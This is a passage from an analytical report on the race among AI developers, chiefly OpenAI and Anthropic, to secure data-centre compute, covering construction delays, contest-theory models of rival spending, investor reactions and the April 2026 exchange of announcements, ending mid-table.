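The estimate of 7 to 8 GW for Anthropic comes from the same OpenAI memo, which described OpenAI's lead as "materially ahead and widening" (Tangermann, *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*). The gap would widen in gigawatts, from 0.5 to at least 4, but the two companies' capacity would grow at nearly the same rate. Anthropic has not published a target for its total capacity, so the last row adds the 14.8 GW of deals that The Information counted to the 1.4 GW Anthropic already had. Some of the new capacity may arrive after 2030.

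Slower percentage growth still means far more construction. OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025. To grow by a steady 74 percent a year, it would have to add nearly 13 GW in 2030 alone. It would average 5.6 GW a year from 2026 to 2030, about the total capacity of the large data centres that opened worldwide in 2025, as counted by the research firm Sightline Climate.

OpenAI and Anthropic also can't outgrow the industry indefinitely. Suppose they hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Epoch AI calculates that they would have 40 percent after about two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. They could reach this limit sooner, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, which is slower than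 the assumed tripling.

### What holds sites up

Electricity is usually the slowest part of building a data center. Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook* puts the wait for a grid connection at two to four years in the main American markets. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that the wait has reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Generating capacity is also short. In July 2026, PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, bought 6.8 GW less capacity for 2028–29 than it needs to meet its reliability standard.

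A developer can avoid the grid by generating power on site, but gas turbines also take several years to arrive. Transformers, which change the voltage of the incoming supply, took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take up to five years, according to The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*. Buyers pay a deposit to hold a place in the queue, typically 10 to 15 percent of the price for on-site power systems. Companies with less money therefore tend to wait longer.

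A finished building may also have to wait for chips. Epoch AI found that the main limits on chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Factories could make enough processors.

Permits and local opposition can add years, as happened at a Stargate campus that Oracle and the developer STACK are building in New Mexico. They planned two gas-fired power plants and asked for emission limits just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,000 public comments, Oracle dropped the turbines in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells, which emit far less. But fuel cells also need gas, and the state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Federal regulators then opened a full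 review of the route. In June, Oracle told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029.

Other delays come from inexperience. The developer DataOne promised the cloud firm Nebius 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025, but by mid-December only about 25 MW was running. Late deliveries added about two months, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the building.

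Opposition has been growing. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71 percent of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that cancellations have since doubled, and puts the investment halted in the third quarter at about $64 billion. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that is about 1.6 GW.

### Are half of America's planned data centres delayed or cancelled?

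This claim began as a forecast about delays worldwide. In February 2026, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) reported that at least 16 GW of the large data centre capacity in Sightline Climate's database was due to open that year, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although such sites normally take 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26 percent of the expected capacity was delayed. Wang concluded that 30 to 50 percent of the 2026 capacity might be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that she was tracking only nine cancelled projects at the time and expected 2026 to beat the previous year's record for new capacity.

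Sightline's forecast of late openings worldwide in 2026 became, as other outlets repeated it, a claim about all planned data centres in the United States. On 1 April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Semafor summarised the article as saying that nearly half of the projects planned for 2026 "are expected to be delayed or canceled". The Tom's Hardware headline *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* then presented the forecast as something that had already happened. In October, KIRO 7's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), an article supplied by an equipment-moving company, discussed why nearly half of all planned projects were delayed or cancelled.

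Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that even the original figures were misleading. According to their satellite data, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. They think Sightline mostly tracks large, publicly announced projects, including many that had no realistic chance of opening in 2026. For instance, Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site.

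SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, so it has an interest in finding fault with Sightline's. Its main evidence is also weaker than it looks. Its forecast of the capacity that hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent over six months, but SemiAnalysis had already left out projects it considered unrealistic and allowed for delays at others. The stable forecast shows that SemiAnalysis predicted the delays well, not that developers met their own dates.

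Other research also suggests that many sites are late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes satellite analysis by the data firm SynMax, which suggests that about 40 percent of American sites due in 2026 will miss their dates by more than three months. These include Microsoft and OpenAI projects, which the companies deny are behind. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) summarises a white paper, funded by the commodities broker Marex, that gives a similar estimate.

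The claim is wrong if taken literally. Perhaps a third to a half of the capacity announced for 2026 will open late, but few projects were being cancelled outright when the claim first appeared, and cancellation mostly affects projects at an early stage. There are very many of these. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of new connections, over 87 percent of it for data centres, in a state whose record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the requested capacity to be phantom demand.

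One test for a serious project is whether the developer has secured at least two of land, a power supply and permits, and preferably all three. A developer could use the same test to judge how much of a rival's target to believe. Even large companies' plans can fail it. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that OpenAI and its partners halted planned Stargate sites in Britain and Norway, and that Oracle moved several of OpenAI's delivery dates from 2027 to 2028.

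### Small sites, rivals' chips and gas generators

Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that the two companies have been looking for data centres of only 20 to 30 MW while they wait for the largest sites. It would take 33 to 50 of these to reach a gigawatt. They are a poor substitute for a very large training site, but they can serve customers, since most requests need only a small group of chips.

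Renting from a rival adds much more compute at once. Colossus 1 alone gave Anthropic compute equal to about a quarter of what it had at the end of 2025, in a building that was already running. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than twice what it spent on all its cloud computing in 2025.

Anthropic also agreed in late September 2026 to buy 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators for $3.4 billion, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times called this the largest known purchase of power equipment by an AI company. The generators could run about 1.2 to 1.4 GW of computing equipment after cooling and other overhead, or less if Anthropic keeps some in reserve. It isn't known where they will go.

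The generators cost about $2 billion per gigawatt, roughly 5 percent of the cost of a complete site. Leaving a gigawatt of chips idle for three months would waste about as much, so the purchase makes sense if it brings a site into use at least three months earlier. Anthropic also avoided much of the wait for new equipment by taking over orders from OnePWR, a Texas company. OnePWR had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase.

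## Why would a rival's target make a developer build more, or less?

A rival's larger target may lead a developer to build more, because it needs more compute to keep up, or less, because each dollar it spends adds less to its chance of winning. Economists study this trade-off using contests, in which each side's spending raises its chance of winning a prize and the losers do not get their money back.

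### The simplest contest

Suppose two developers spend x and y on compute and compete for a prize worth V, such as the future profits of the leading AI company. The first developer wins with probability x/(x + y). Economists call this a lottery contest because spending works like buying lottery tickets. The model goes back to work by Gordon Tullock in 1980. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) also uses the formula when players share the prize in proportion to their spending.

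The first developer's expected profit is:

V·x/(x + y) − x

An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², which is worth V·y/(x + y)². The developer should keep spending until that value falls to one dollar:

V·y/(x + y)² = 1, so (x + y)² = Vy and x = √(Vy) − y

This is the developer's best response if the rival spends less than V. If the rival spends V or more, the developer's best response is to spend nothing. The table shows an example with a prize of $400 billion.

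| Rival spends | Best response | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $91bn | 65% | $167bn |
| $100bn | $100bn | 50% | $100bn |
| $200bn | $83bn | 29% | $34bn |
| $400bn | $0 | 0% | $0 |

A developer spends the most in response when its rival spends a quarter of the prize. If the rival spends less than that, the developer is ahead, and defending its lead is worth the extra spending. When the rival is at $50 billion, for example, the developer adds about 41 cents for each extra dollar the rival spends. If the rival spends more than a quarter of the prize, the developer is behind, and its own spending achieves too little to justify matching the rival's increases. When the rival is at $200 billion, the developer cuts about 29 cents for each extra dollar. The number b, which is positive in an arms race and zero in an ordinary boom, can therefore be positive or negative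 within a single contest.

On this logic, when a rival raises its target, a developer with more compute than the rival should build more, and one with less should build less. Anthropic started 2026 with less capacity than OpenAI, yet it kept signing deals. But its revenue was also growing very fast, and in the model a larger prize, V, raises everyone's spending. If V doubles, two equal players each spend twice as much.

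Ghosh and Goldberg prove that two equal developers in the model always settle quickly rather than escalating endlessly. If one starts at $50 billion, the other responds with $91 billion, the first then moves to $99.8 billion, and both are soon at $100 billion. When one developer has higher costs or values the prize less, the two may never settle.

With n equal players, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend:

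V(n − 1)/n

Two players competing for the $400 billion prize spend $200 billion in total, three spend $267 billion, and five spend $320 billion. As the field grows, each player spends less but the group spends more, and n players together keep only 1/n of the prize as profit. In a contest among five equals, each would cut its spending by about 38 cents if one of the others spent a dollar more. Competition can therefore produce very high spending even when no company responds to a rival's increase by building more.

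### The value of committing first

So far the players have chosen at the same time, or taken turns without making lasting commitments. A company that can commit first may change what the others do. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that in a two-player contest, a favourite that can commit first will spend more than it otherwise would, and an underdog that can commit first will spend less.

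For example, suppose the prize is worth $400 billion to one developer (the favourite) and $300 billion to the other (the underdog), perhaps because the favourite has more customers. If they choose at the same time, the favourite spends about $98 billion and the underdog $73 billion. If the favourite commits first, it spends $133 billion and the underdog cuts back to $67 billion. If the underdog commits first, it spends only $56 billion and the favourite spends slightly less than before, $94 billion. Total spending is therefore highest when the favourite goes first. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested this in an experiment. Favourites who moved first did overcommit, underdogs often chose the best response, and the players spent significantly more of the prize's value than in the version without commitment.

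Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proves that committing first raises a player's profit in a contest among more than two equals, but not in a contest between two. With five equal companies and a prize of $400 billion, the formulas imply that the company that commits first should spend $175 billion instead of $64 billion. The other four then cut back to about $44 billion each, and the first company's profit rises from $16 billion to $25 billion.

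That gain depends on the others believing the commitment and still being free to cut back. If all five tried to be first, they would together commit $875 billion for a prize of $400 billion. The Bank for International Settlements has modelled this sort of overbuilding in more detail. Frontier developers have all been signing long contracts at about the same time, so they may well not be free to cut back.

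The contest also leaves out any danger the players pose to one another, such as the shared risk of catastrophe in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Scarce chips and slow construction

Chips, power and sites are scarce, so one developer's purchase can leave less for the others. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) reports that in Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the United States, the share of rentable space that was empty fell below 1 percent in 2024. The simple contest leaves out this scarcity and assumes that anyone can buy as much compute as they can pay for.

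Suppose two developers each have $100 billion of compute and are competing for a prize of $400 billion. If there is no shortage, an extra dollar of compute is worth exactly one dollar to either of them. If suppliers can deliver only $200 billion of compute in total, the extra dollar of compute has to come from the rival, and it is worth two dollars because the rival's compute also shrinks. A developer that expects its rival to buy heavily therefore has a reason to buy sooner and accept a higher price. In the short run, this rush to buy raises prices much more than it adds to the world's compute.

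This is a good reason to reserve capacity early, but a developer that hoards chips has to pay for them while they quickly lose value. SpaceX chose to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic rather than withhold it.

Construction time also matters, because a developer has to order compute a year or two before it knows how much its customers will want. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an illustrative example in which $50 billion of compute used to serve customers might support $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar spent on compute would then bring in three dollars if customers use it, and would be lost if nobody does. On those figures, a developer should keep ordering as long as there is at least a one-in-three chance that customers will need the extra capacity, which usually means ordering more than its central forecast suggests. If a dollar of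 compute brought in only two dollars, the chance would have to be at least one in two, and the developer should order for its central forecast.

A rival's target can shift this calculation in both directions. If the rival will have spare capacity, it can serve customers the developer turns away and may keep them, so running short costs the developer more. But plentiful capacity pushes prices down, which makes the developer's own extra capacity less profitable.

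### Capacity that discourages rivals

A company might build in order to discourage others. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that existing companies can keep newcomers out by having enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if some of it is unused. Capacity deters entry partly because the decision to build it is irreversible. Dixit (1979) analysed how an established company's investment can change what a potential entrant expects after entry. A company that has already paid for its plant will produce a lot and accept a low price, so the newcomer should expect low profits.

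AI data centres have the right cost structure for this, because electricity is a small part of the total. Once a site exists, its owner does better to sell compute at a quarter of the full cost than to switch the site off. A rival that hasn't built yet would lose heavily at that price. Contracts can have the same effect on a company that rents. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic therefore saves nothing by leaving those servers idle. The SpaceX contract is a much weaker commitment because it has a 90-day notice period.

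There are also good reasons to doubt that deterrence explains much of the current building. Extra capacity deters a rival only if it could flood the market, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, was still telling analysts in October 2026 that demand exceeded supply. Uncertainty about demand also makes deterrence more expensive, because a company has to install more capacity to be confident of keeping others out. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Kovenock and colleagues, 1995) found a wide range of possible behaviour, depending on the fixed cost of setting up, the price of capacity and each side's production costs. Evidence from 38 chemical product industries also counts against the theory, since existing companies there rarely built excess capacity to keep entrants out.

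Large targets probably do more to discourage newcomers than to make OpenAI, Google or Anthropic scale back. Amodei expects AI to end up with three or perhaps four main companies, like cloud computing, because entry takes so much money and skill. Even a newcomer with $100 billion would be betting that it could do everything else the existing companies do, and its entry would reduce the profits it hoped to share.

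### When an announcement changes a rival's plans

An announcement is cheap talk if the developer loses nothing by making or abandoning it. Such a bluff can still work when outsiders can't tell who is serious. In the software industry, vaporware is a product that a company announces but may never deliver. *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) shows that false announcements can persist when only the announcer knows whether it has a product to sell.

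Silence can also discourage rivals. Ofek and Turut (2013), in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, study an established company and a potential rival that are both unsure how large the market for a new product will be. If the established company announces a product, it may scare the rival off, but it may also reveal that it thinks the market is promising. Which strategy is best depends on how well the company can forecast the market and on how much an announcement helps it with customers:

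- A company that forecasts poorly and gains little from customers' advance interest may bluff.
- A company that forecasts well and gains little may stay silent, so that the rival remains pessimistic.
- A company that forecasts well and gains a lot will announce truthfully.

Compute targets have something like the customer benefit in this model, since they can reassure investors and large customers that there will be enough capacity. They also reveal information about the prize, and slightly good news about its value can outweigh the discouragement from a rival's higher spending. Suppose a rival doubles its spending from $100 billion to $200 billion. If the prize is $400 billion, the developer should cut its own spending from $100 billion to $83 billion. But if the announcement leads it to raise its estimate of the prize by 12.5 percent, to $450 billion, it should stay at $100 billion. If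 it comes to believe the prize is $800 billion, it should spend $200 billion too. So a company that announces a huge target to intimidate its rivals may instead convince them that the market is worth competing for.

The most relevant evidence on real announcements comes from paper mills. Christensen and Caves (1997), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, examined which announced expansions were later abandoned by companies in eleven North American pulp and paper industries. A company was more likely to abandon a project when rivals then announced projects it hadn't expected. Estimates in a supplement to the paper imply that each unexpected project raised the odds of abandonment by about a quarter, or by about 60 percent if it was in the same region.

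However, this happened only in the less concentrated industries. Where a few companies held most of the capacity, unexpected announcements by rivals made companies more likely to complete their own announced projects. Frontier AI has only a handful of serious competitors, so it more closely resembles the second group. I would give this result only moderate weight, because paper is a standard product with fairly predictable demand, and completing an announced project is different from raising a target in response to a rival.

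The same data suggest which announcements to believe. Projects that Christensen and Caves coded as having "no date", which presumably means no stated completion date, had about 30 times the odds of abandonment. Companies with small market shares announced a disproportionate number of projects and abandoned more of them. A company's record of finishing earlier projects made no statistically clear difference to the odds of abandonment. That last result counts against the argument, quoted in Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm's work on product announcements, that companies will avoid lying because a damaged reputation would hurt them later.

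A compute target is more credible when the company would lose money by dropping it, when outsiders can watch the site being built, or when a false statement could lead to legal action. Anthropic would lose money by dropping the obligations in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and could face legal action for misstating them. Altman's target of 250 GW by 2033 met none of the three conditions when he set it. Delay is weak evidence of bluffing, though. Of 123 important software products that companies announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, 47 percent were more than three months late.

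### Amodei's bankruptcy argument

Amodei argues for restraint because a large enough mistake would end the company, whereas in the contest model a developer can lose its stake and carry on. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years at that pace would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to arrange, so Anthropic would have to order the compute to support that revenue well before it knew whether the revenue would come.

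If the company ordered $1 trillion of compute a year and its revenue came in at $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on earth" could save it. It would lose at least $200 billion a year, and he assumed that the compute contracts would run for five years. Errors in forecasting growth could also leave revenue far below $1 trillion. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027. If tenfold growth arrived a year late, it would be $100 billion.

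Amodei asked whether there was much to gain from buying $1 trillion of compute a year instead of $300 billion. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." Amodei accepted that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also thought research had diminishing returns at that scale, and said the industry could not produce the trillions of dollars' worth of compute that Patel's reasoning seemed to call for.

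The disagreement is about how much a temporary lead is worth. A developer that can wait for an overextended rival to fail and then catch up shouldn't match the rival's spending. But waiting is much more dangerous if the rival could use a year of extra compute to pull permanently ahead.

Amodei's argument is strongest against ordering for the most optimistic forecast. It is less convincing as a case for ordering little, because a developer can rent out capacity it doesn't need, as SpaceX did, or use it for research. Renting it out would be much harder if demand fell short across the industry and everyone had spare chips. Amodei himself described a company that overestimates demand as unprofitable but with plenty of compute for research, and one that underestimates it as profitable but short of research compute.

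He said Anthropic's purchases were comparable to those of the biggest players, and that it had bought enough for quite strong growth but not for another year of tenfold growth. He criticised other companies' judgement, saying he suspected that some of them "have not written down the spreadsheet". He had earlier told Fortune that the industry's infrastructure announcements were "kind of frothy".

Events since then have supported both sides of his calculation. Tenfold growth a year is about 1.8-fold growth a quarter, but Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. It then needed compute quickly, and the premium it agreed to pay SpaceX is a rough measure of what underbuilding can cost. But growth slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Kahn points out that Anthropic has to pay for its compute over many years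 while its customers can leave at any time.

Anthropic still seems to be following a version of Amodei's rule. Mowshowitz reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, almost twice the purchase and lease payments due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its later obligations are far larger, so this protects it against a bad year or two but not against a lasting fall in demand.

### Why other executives would rather build too much

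Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, took the opposite view on the company's second-quarter earnings call in 2024, saying that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (quoted in Dubach, *AI Capex Arms Race*). But in November 2025 he told the BBC that the boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company, including Google, would be immune if it ended badly. Mark Zuckerberg has also accepted that AI could be a bubble, though Meta has kept spending.

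Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, cites customer demand as a reason to build. In October 2026 he told investors that "the opportunity remains extraordinary" and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installed capacity, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). He expects sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, to grow 40 percent in each of the next two years. These statements are consistent with a race but would also make sense without one, because underinvesting could mean losing ground to Microsoft or just turning away paying customers.

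Pichai and Amodei differ largely because of their companies' finances. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). If 25% of its 2026 capital budget turned out to be worthless, it would lose about $50 billion, or roughly six months' profit. That would be painful, but Alphabet would survive it and could use many of the chips for search and advertising. Anthropic's operations and investments have to support each other much more closely, so the same rival target can reasonably make Google build more and Anthropic hesitate.

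Goswami describes a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by competing hard whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. He argues that falling behind in AI threatens a large company's existence, while overinvesting costs it only money. This argument fits the hyperscalers better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which Goswami compares with the telecoms companies that borrowed to lay fibre in the 1990s and failed.

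A prisoner's dilemma is also an odd explanation for an arms race, because if heavy investment is the best choice whatever the others do, a rival's new target gives a company no reason to change its plans. Everyone spends a great deal, but b is zero. Rivals' targets matter only if a company's payoff from building depends on how much its rivals build.

Buntz (2026), in *The gunslinger's dilemma*, suggests that rivals' spending could lead a developer to build more by changing the risks to its executives' careers. An executive who holds back will look disciplined if demand disappoints, but may leave the company short of capacity and customers if demand holds up. An executive who spends heavily can
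say, if demand disappoints, that the whole industry made the same mistake. That excuse works only if other companies are spending too, so each increase in rivals' budgets makes a large budget safer for the executive, even if it doesn't improve the return on the investment. This is Buntz's reasoning rather than evidence about particular executives, but it is a plausible source of imitation.

### What investors reward

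OpenAI and Anthropic need outside money, so investors' comparisons can affect what they are able to build. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could all list their shares within the year at values above $1 trillion. Investors saw Anthropic as the leader, largely because of its early focus on business customers. Google was also planning to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. A company competing for investors' money has a reason to publicise its capacity, as OpenAI did in the April memo comparing itself with Anthropic. But the incentive may be modest, because Axios expected most large investors to buy shares in all of the leading AI companies, with momentum mattering only "at the margins".

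The record is clearer for the large listed companies, because their share prices react within hours of a new spending plan. The January and February figures come from Bisnow's *Why Wall Street Is Punishing Amazon, But Not Google*, and most of the October figures come from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

| When in 2026 | Company | Spending plan | Shares | Growth reported |
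|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Meta | $115–135bn in 2026 | No sell-off | – |
| Early February | Alphabet | $175–185bn in 2026 | No sell-off | Cloud up 48% |
| Early February | Amazon | $200bn in 2026 | Down 5.5% by the next day's close | AWS up 24% |
| 28 October | Microsoft | 2026 budget cut to $170bn | Up about 4% after hours | Azure cloud up 48% |
| 28 October | Alphabet | Significant increase in 2027 | Down almost 13% the next day | Cloud up 103%, Search up 12% |
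| 29 October | Amazon | $220bn for 2026 unchanged | Down about 7% after hours | AWS up 39%, advertising up 12% |

In February, investors seemed to object to spending that hadn't yet produced faster growth. Amazon's planned increase surprised them, and AWS was growing more slowly than its main competitors. Jassy replied that AWS was a much larger business, so the same percentage growth was harder to achieve. Microsoft's shares had fallen a week earlier after Azure's growth slowed by one percentage point, to 39 percent. Alphabet planned to nearly double its spending, but its cloud business was growing rapidly.

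By October, rapid cloud growth was no longer enough to reassure investors. Alphabet's cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its shares lost about $500 billion in value in what Chittum calls the worst trading day in the company's history. AWS was growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years, but Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for investments, had fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year. AI spending alone doesn't explain either fall, because Alphabet's search business and Amazon's advertising business both grew more slowly than analysts expected, and both companies missed forecasts for revenue and profit.

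*AI capex guidance and stock returns*, a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, is a more systematic attempt to separate these effects. It compares five large American technology companies' share returns around their quarterly results from 2019 to 2025 with the returns expected from the wider market's movements. After allowing for earnings surprises, increases in planned capital spending had no reliable effect. Cuts went with higher returns than unchanged or unclear plans. This evidence is suggestive at best, because five companies over seven years provide at most 140 announcements, and probably few cuts. The rise in Microsoft's shares in October fits the pattern, but the company also beat forecasts that day, and it had cut its budget only because suppliers were late.

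Investors therefore don't seem to reward a large target for its own sake. But they compare companies' growth, and a cloud company that runs out of capacity can't grow as fast as its rivals. This gives executives a reason to keep up with competitors even when investors dislike the spending. Amazon, for example, raised its budget for the year by another 10 percent five months after its shares fell in February.

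## Do developers respond to their rivals, or to the same rising demand?

Developers' own sales explain the recent growth in compute purchases better than their rivals' announcements do. Anthropic planned modestly while OpenAI's targets were at their highest, and bought heavily only after its own revenue rose sharply. Rivalry still matters, because customers can switch to another company when one is short of capacity. There appears to be no published estimate of how much one AI developer builds in response to another.

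### What each explanation predicts

Developers' compute targets could rise together because developers react to one another, or because better models are bringing all of them more customers. Targets could also rise because suppliers such as Amazon and Nvidia give several developers money to spend on the suppliers' products. More than one of these explanations could be true, but each would produce different evidence.

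| | Reaction to rivals | Rising demand | Supplier finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Plans rise some months after a rival's do | Plans rise after a jump in sales or a shortage | Plans rise when a supplier invests or gives a guarantee |
| Size | Follows the rival's capacity | Follows the developer's own sales | Follows what suppliers can make and finance |
| Wording, especially in private | Rivals' capacity | Orders the company cannot fill | Terms that link investment to purchases |
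| If demand weakens | Each company keeps building while its rivals do | Companies cut back, starting with those losing customers | Building continues until suppliers' money runs short |

The last row would be the most informative, but the industry hasn't yet had a real slump. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing, but four quarters of growth at that rate would more than quadruple it. When a slump does come, long contracts will also make developers' spending harder to interpret. Anthropic projects that it will incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease obligations by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. It would have to keep paying for much of that compute even if it wanted to stop, and outsiders could mistake this for an effort to keep up with rivals.

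### The exchange of April 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to go public, made a series of announcements that looked like replies to each other.

| Date | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 31 March | OpenAI | Closes a $122bn funding round |
| Monday 6 April | Anthropic | Announces its deal with Google and Broadcom |
| Wednesday 8 April | OpenAI | Sends investors a memo comparing its compute with Anthropic's |
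| Thursday 9 April | OpenAI | Pauses a project in Britain, citing energy costs |
| Monday 20 April | Anthropic | Announces up to 5 GW from Amazon |
| 21 or 22 April | OpenAI | Publishes its target of 30 GW by 2030 |
| Wednesday 29 April | OpenAI | Announces that it has passed its 10 GW goal |

Only the date of the public 30 GW figure is uncertain. Mujtaba places it one day after the Amazon deal, which would make it 21 April. The figure was public by 22 April at the latest, when Mukherjee (2026) summarised OpenAI's post in *OpenAI aims to develop 30 GW computing capacity by 2030*.

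Anthropic (2026) gave the capacity of the Google deal only as "multiple gigawatts" in its announcement. The figure of about 3.5 GW comes from a securities filing that Broadcom made the same day, as reported in *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (Pattanaik, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion.

OpenAI sent its memo two days later with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to taekim. It argued that capacity now limited what AI companies could sell. More compute would let it train better models and produce each answer more cheaply, and the extra sales would pay for more compute. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic was on a "meaningfully smaller curve" and that Anthropic's customers were bearing the consequences of its short-sightedness, whereas OpenAI could serve hundreds of millions of people and be generous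 to software developers.

The memo also criticised Amodei, who had accused unnamed competitors of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. OpenAI replied that his caution now looked like a failure to see how fast demand would arrive. As evidence, it cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that a compute shortage might be one reason Anthropic released Mythos, its newest model, only to selected partners. Ghaffary, in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic responded by pointing to its finance chief's earlier statement about the Google deal.

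The memo's reasoning did not fit recent events well. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI, but its share of American companies' spending on AI had risen to 40 percent, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50 to 27 percent, according to Quartz.

Twelve days after the memo, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud, with nearly 1 GW of capacity due by the end of 2026. In the same announcement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its growth had hurt reliability, especially at peak hours, and promised meaningful new capacity within three months. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) treated the deal as a sign that Anthropic would spend heavily on compute, which OpenAI had been advertising as its own advantage.

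The order of events is much weaker evidence of a race than it looks. Altman had already given the 30 GW figure on 28 October 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025) reports that he called this only a starting point and hoped eventually to build a gigawatt every week. The memo's main argument also predated Anthropic's Google deal. In its funding announcement of 31 March, OpenAI (2026) described the same cycle of compute, better models and revenue in almost the same words. The memo's new element was the comparison with Anthropic.

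Anthropic is equally unlikely to have arranged the Amazon deal in reply to the memo. The contract covers ten years and several generations of chips, and came with a new investment by Amazon, so the two companies had probably begun negotiating long before the memo. The memo could have affected when Anthropic announced the deal or how frankly it discussed its outages, though customers had already been complaining about the outages for weeks.

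Anthropic may still have been reacting to OpenAI's $1.4 trillion total more slowly. It had known about the total since October, and six months is long enough to negotiate a large contract. But in December, when OpenAI's total had not changed, Anthropic was planning to spend only $180 billion through 2029, and Amodei criticised the companies that were spending more. OpenAI then lowered its total to about $600 billion in February. Anthropic made its largest purchases after that, so the two companies' plans moved in opposite directions for several months. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between December and April.

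OpenAI's last announcement of the month, *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), reported that the company had secured more than 10 GW in the United States, three years before its deadline, and had added over 3 GW in the previous 90 days. Most of the 10 GW existed only in contracts. *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (Carroll, 2026) reported that about a week before the announcement, OpenAI's own chart had put the capacity it had identified at just over 8 GW. Either OpenAI closed a large deal in between or it counted capacity differently.

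The note in which Altman told employees about the 250 GW goal in September 2025 is better evidence that developers respond to their rivals. He cited rivals' resources as a reason to build, writing, "We are in a compute competition against better-resourced companies," and added that OpenAI had to keep its lead. The Information took the better-resourced companies to be Google and Meta. However, he didn't mention a particular rival's capacity, and OpenAI lowered its spending total five months later even though Google and Meta had just raised their budgets.

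### How much demand can explain

OpenAI's revenue and compute have grown at almost exactly the same rate, according to figures from its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). Friar also said that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears.

| Year | Annualised revenue | Capacity | Revenue per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
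| 2023 | $2bn | 0.2 GW | $10bn |
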